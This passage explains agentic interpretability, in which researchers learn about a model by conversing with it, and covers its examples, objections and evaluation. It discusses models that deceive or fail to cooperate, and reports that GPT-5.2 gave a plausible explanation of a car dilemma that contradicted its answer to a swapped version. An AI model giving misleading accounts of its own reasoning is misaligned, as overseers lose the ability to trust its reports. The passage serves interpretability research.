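Their examples are hypothetical. In one, developers talk to a model trained on their project's whole history of code and experiments, and the model suggests patterns they have missed. In another, a talking version of AlphaZero questions a chess player and sets puzzles just beyond the player's ability. This would extend the study with four grandmasters. In a third, researchers question a model while altering its activations, much as neurosurgeons talk to patients during awake brain surgery.

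Kim and colleagues accept that their approach may be the wrong tool if a model does not cooperate or deceives people, and they recommend inspective methods for high-stakes safety work. In 2025 they thought that most advanced models did not consistently show severe deception, so people should learn from them while they could. They also argue that it would be hard for a deceptive model to avoid contradicting itself in a long conversation, especially while researchers were changing its activations. But GPT-5.2's account of the car dilemma was plausible on its own, and the contradiction appeared only when researchers ran the swapped version. A long conversation would have exposed the contradiction only if someone had asked about that version.

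Another objection is that a conversation leaves nothing for others to examine, while an inspective method produces a graph or list that everyone can see. Kim and colleagues reply that the model could write a summary at the end, like meeting notes, which people could check and improve. The summary would help people compare what they had learned, but it would be another of the model's accounts of itself. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that the result is hard to reproduce because it depends on the path the conversation takes. A record of the exact edits and the model's answers, like the one CHIVE keeps, would be easier for others to check.

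Evaluation is difficult for the same reason. The person's replies are part of the method, so nobody can fully test it without people, and no two conversations will be alike. Kim and colleagues suggest measuring the results of the conversation. For example, the person could try to predict which new requests the model would refuse, or a chess player could see whether their rating had improved. During development, language models could stand in for people to save time and money, though Hong and Roth's results are a reason for caution.

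As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested agentic interpretability with people. A test could have one group talk to a model that adapts to them while another group reads the same facts in a transcript of someone else's conversation, to separate the effect of adaptation from the effect of extra information. Both groups would then predict the model's answers to new questions.
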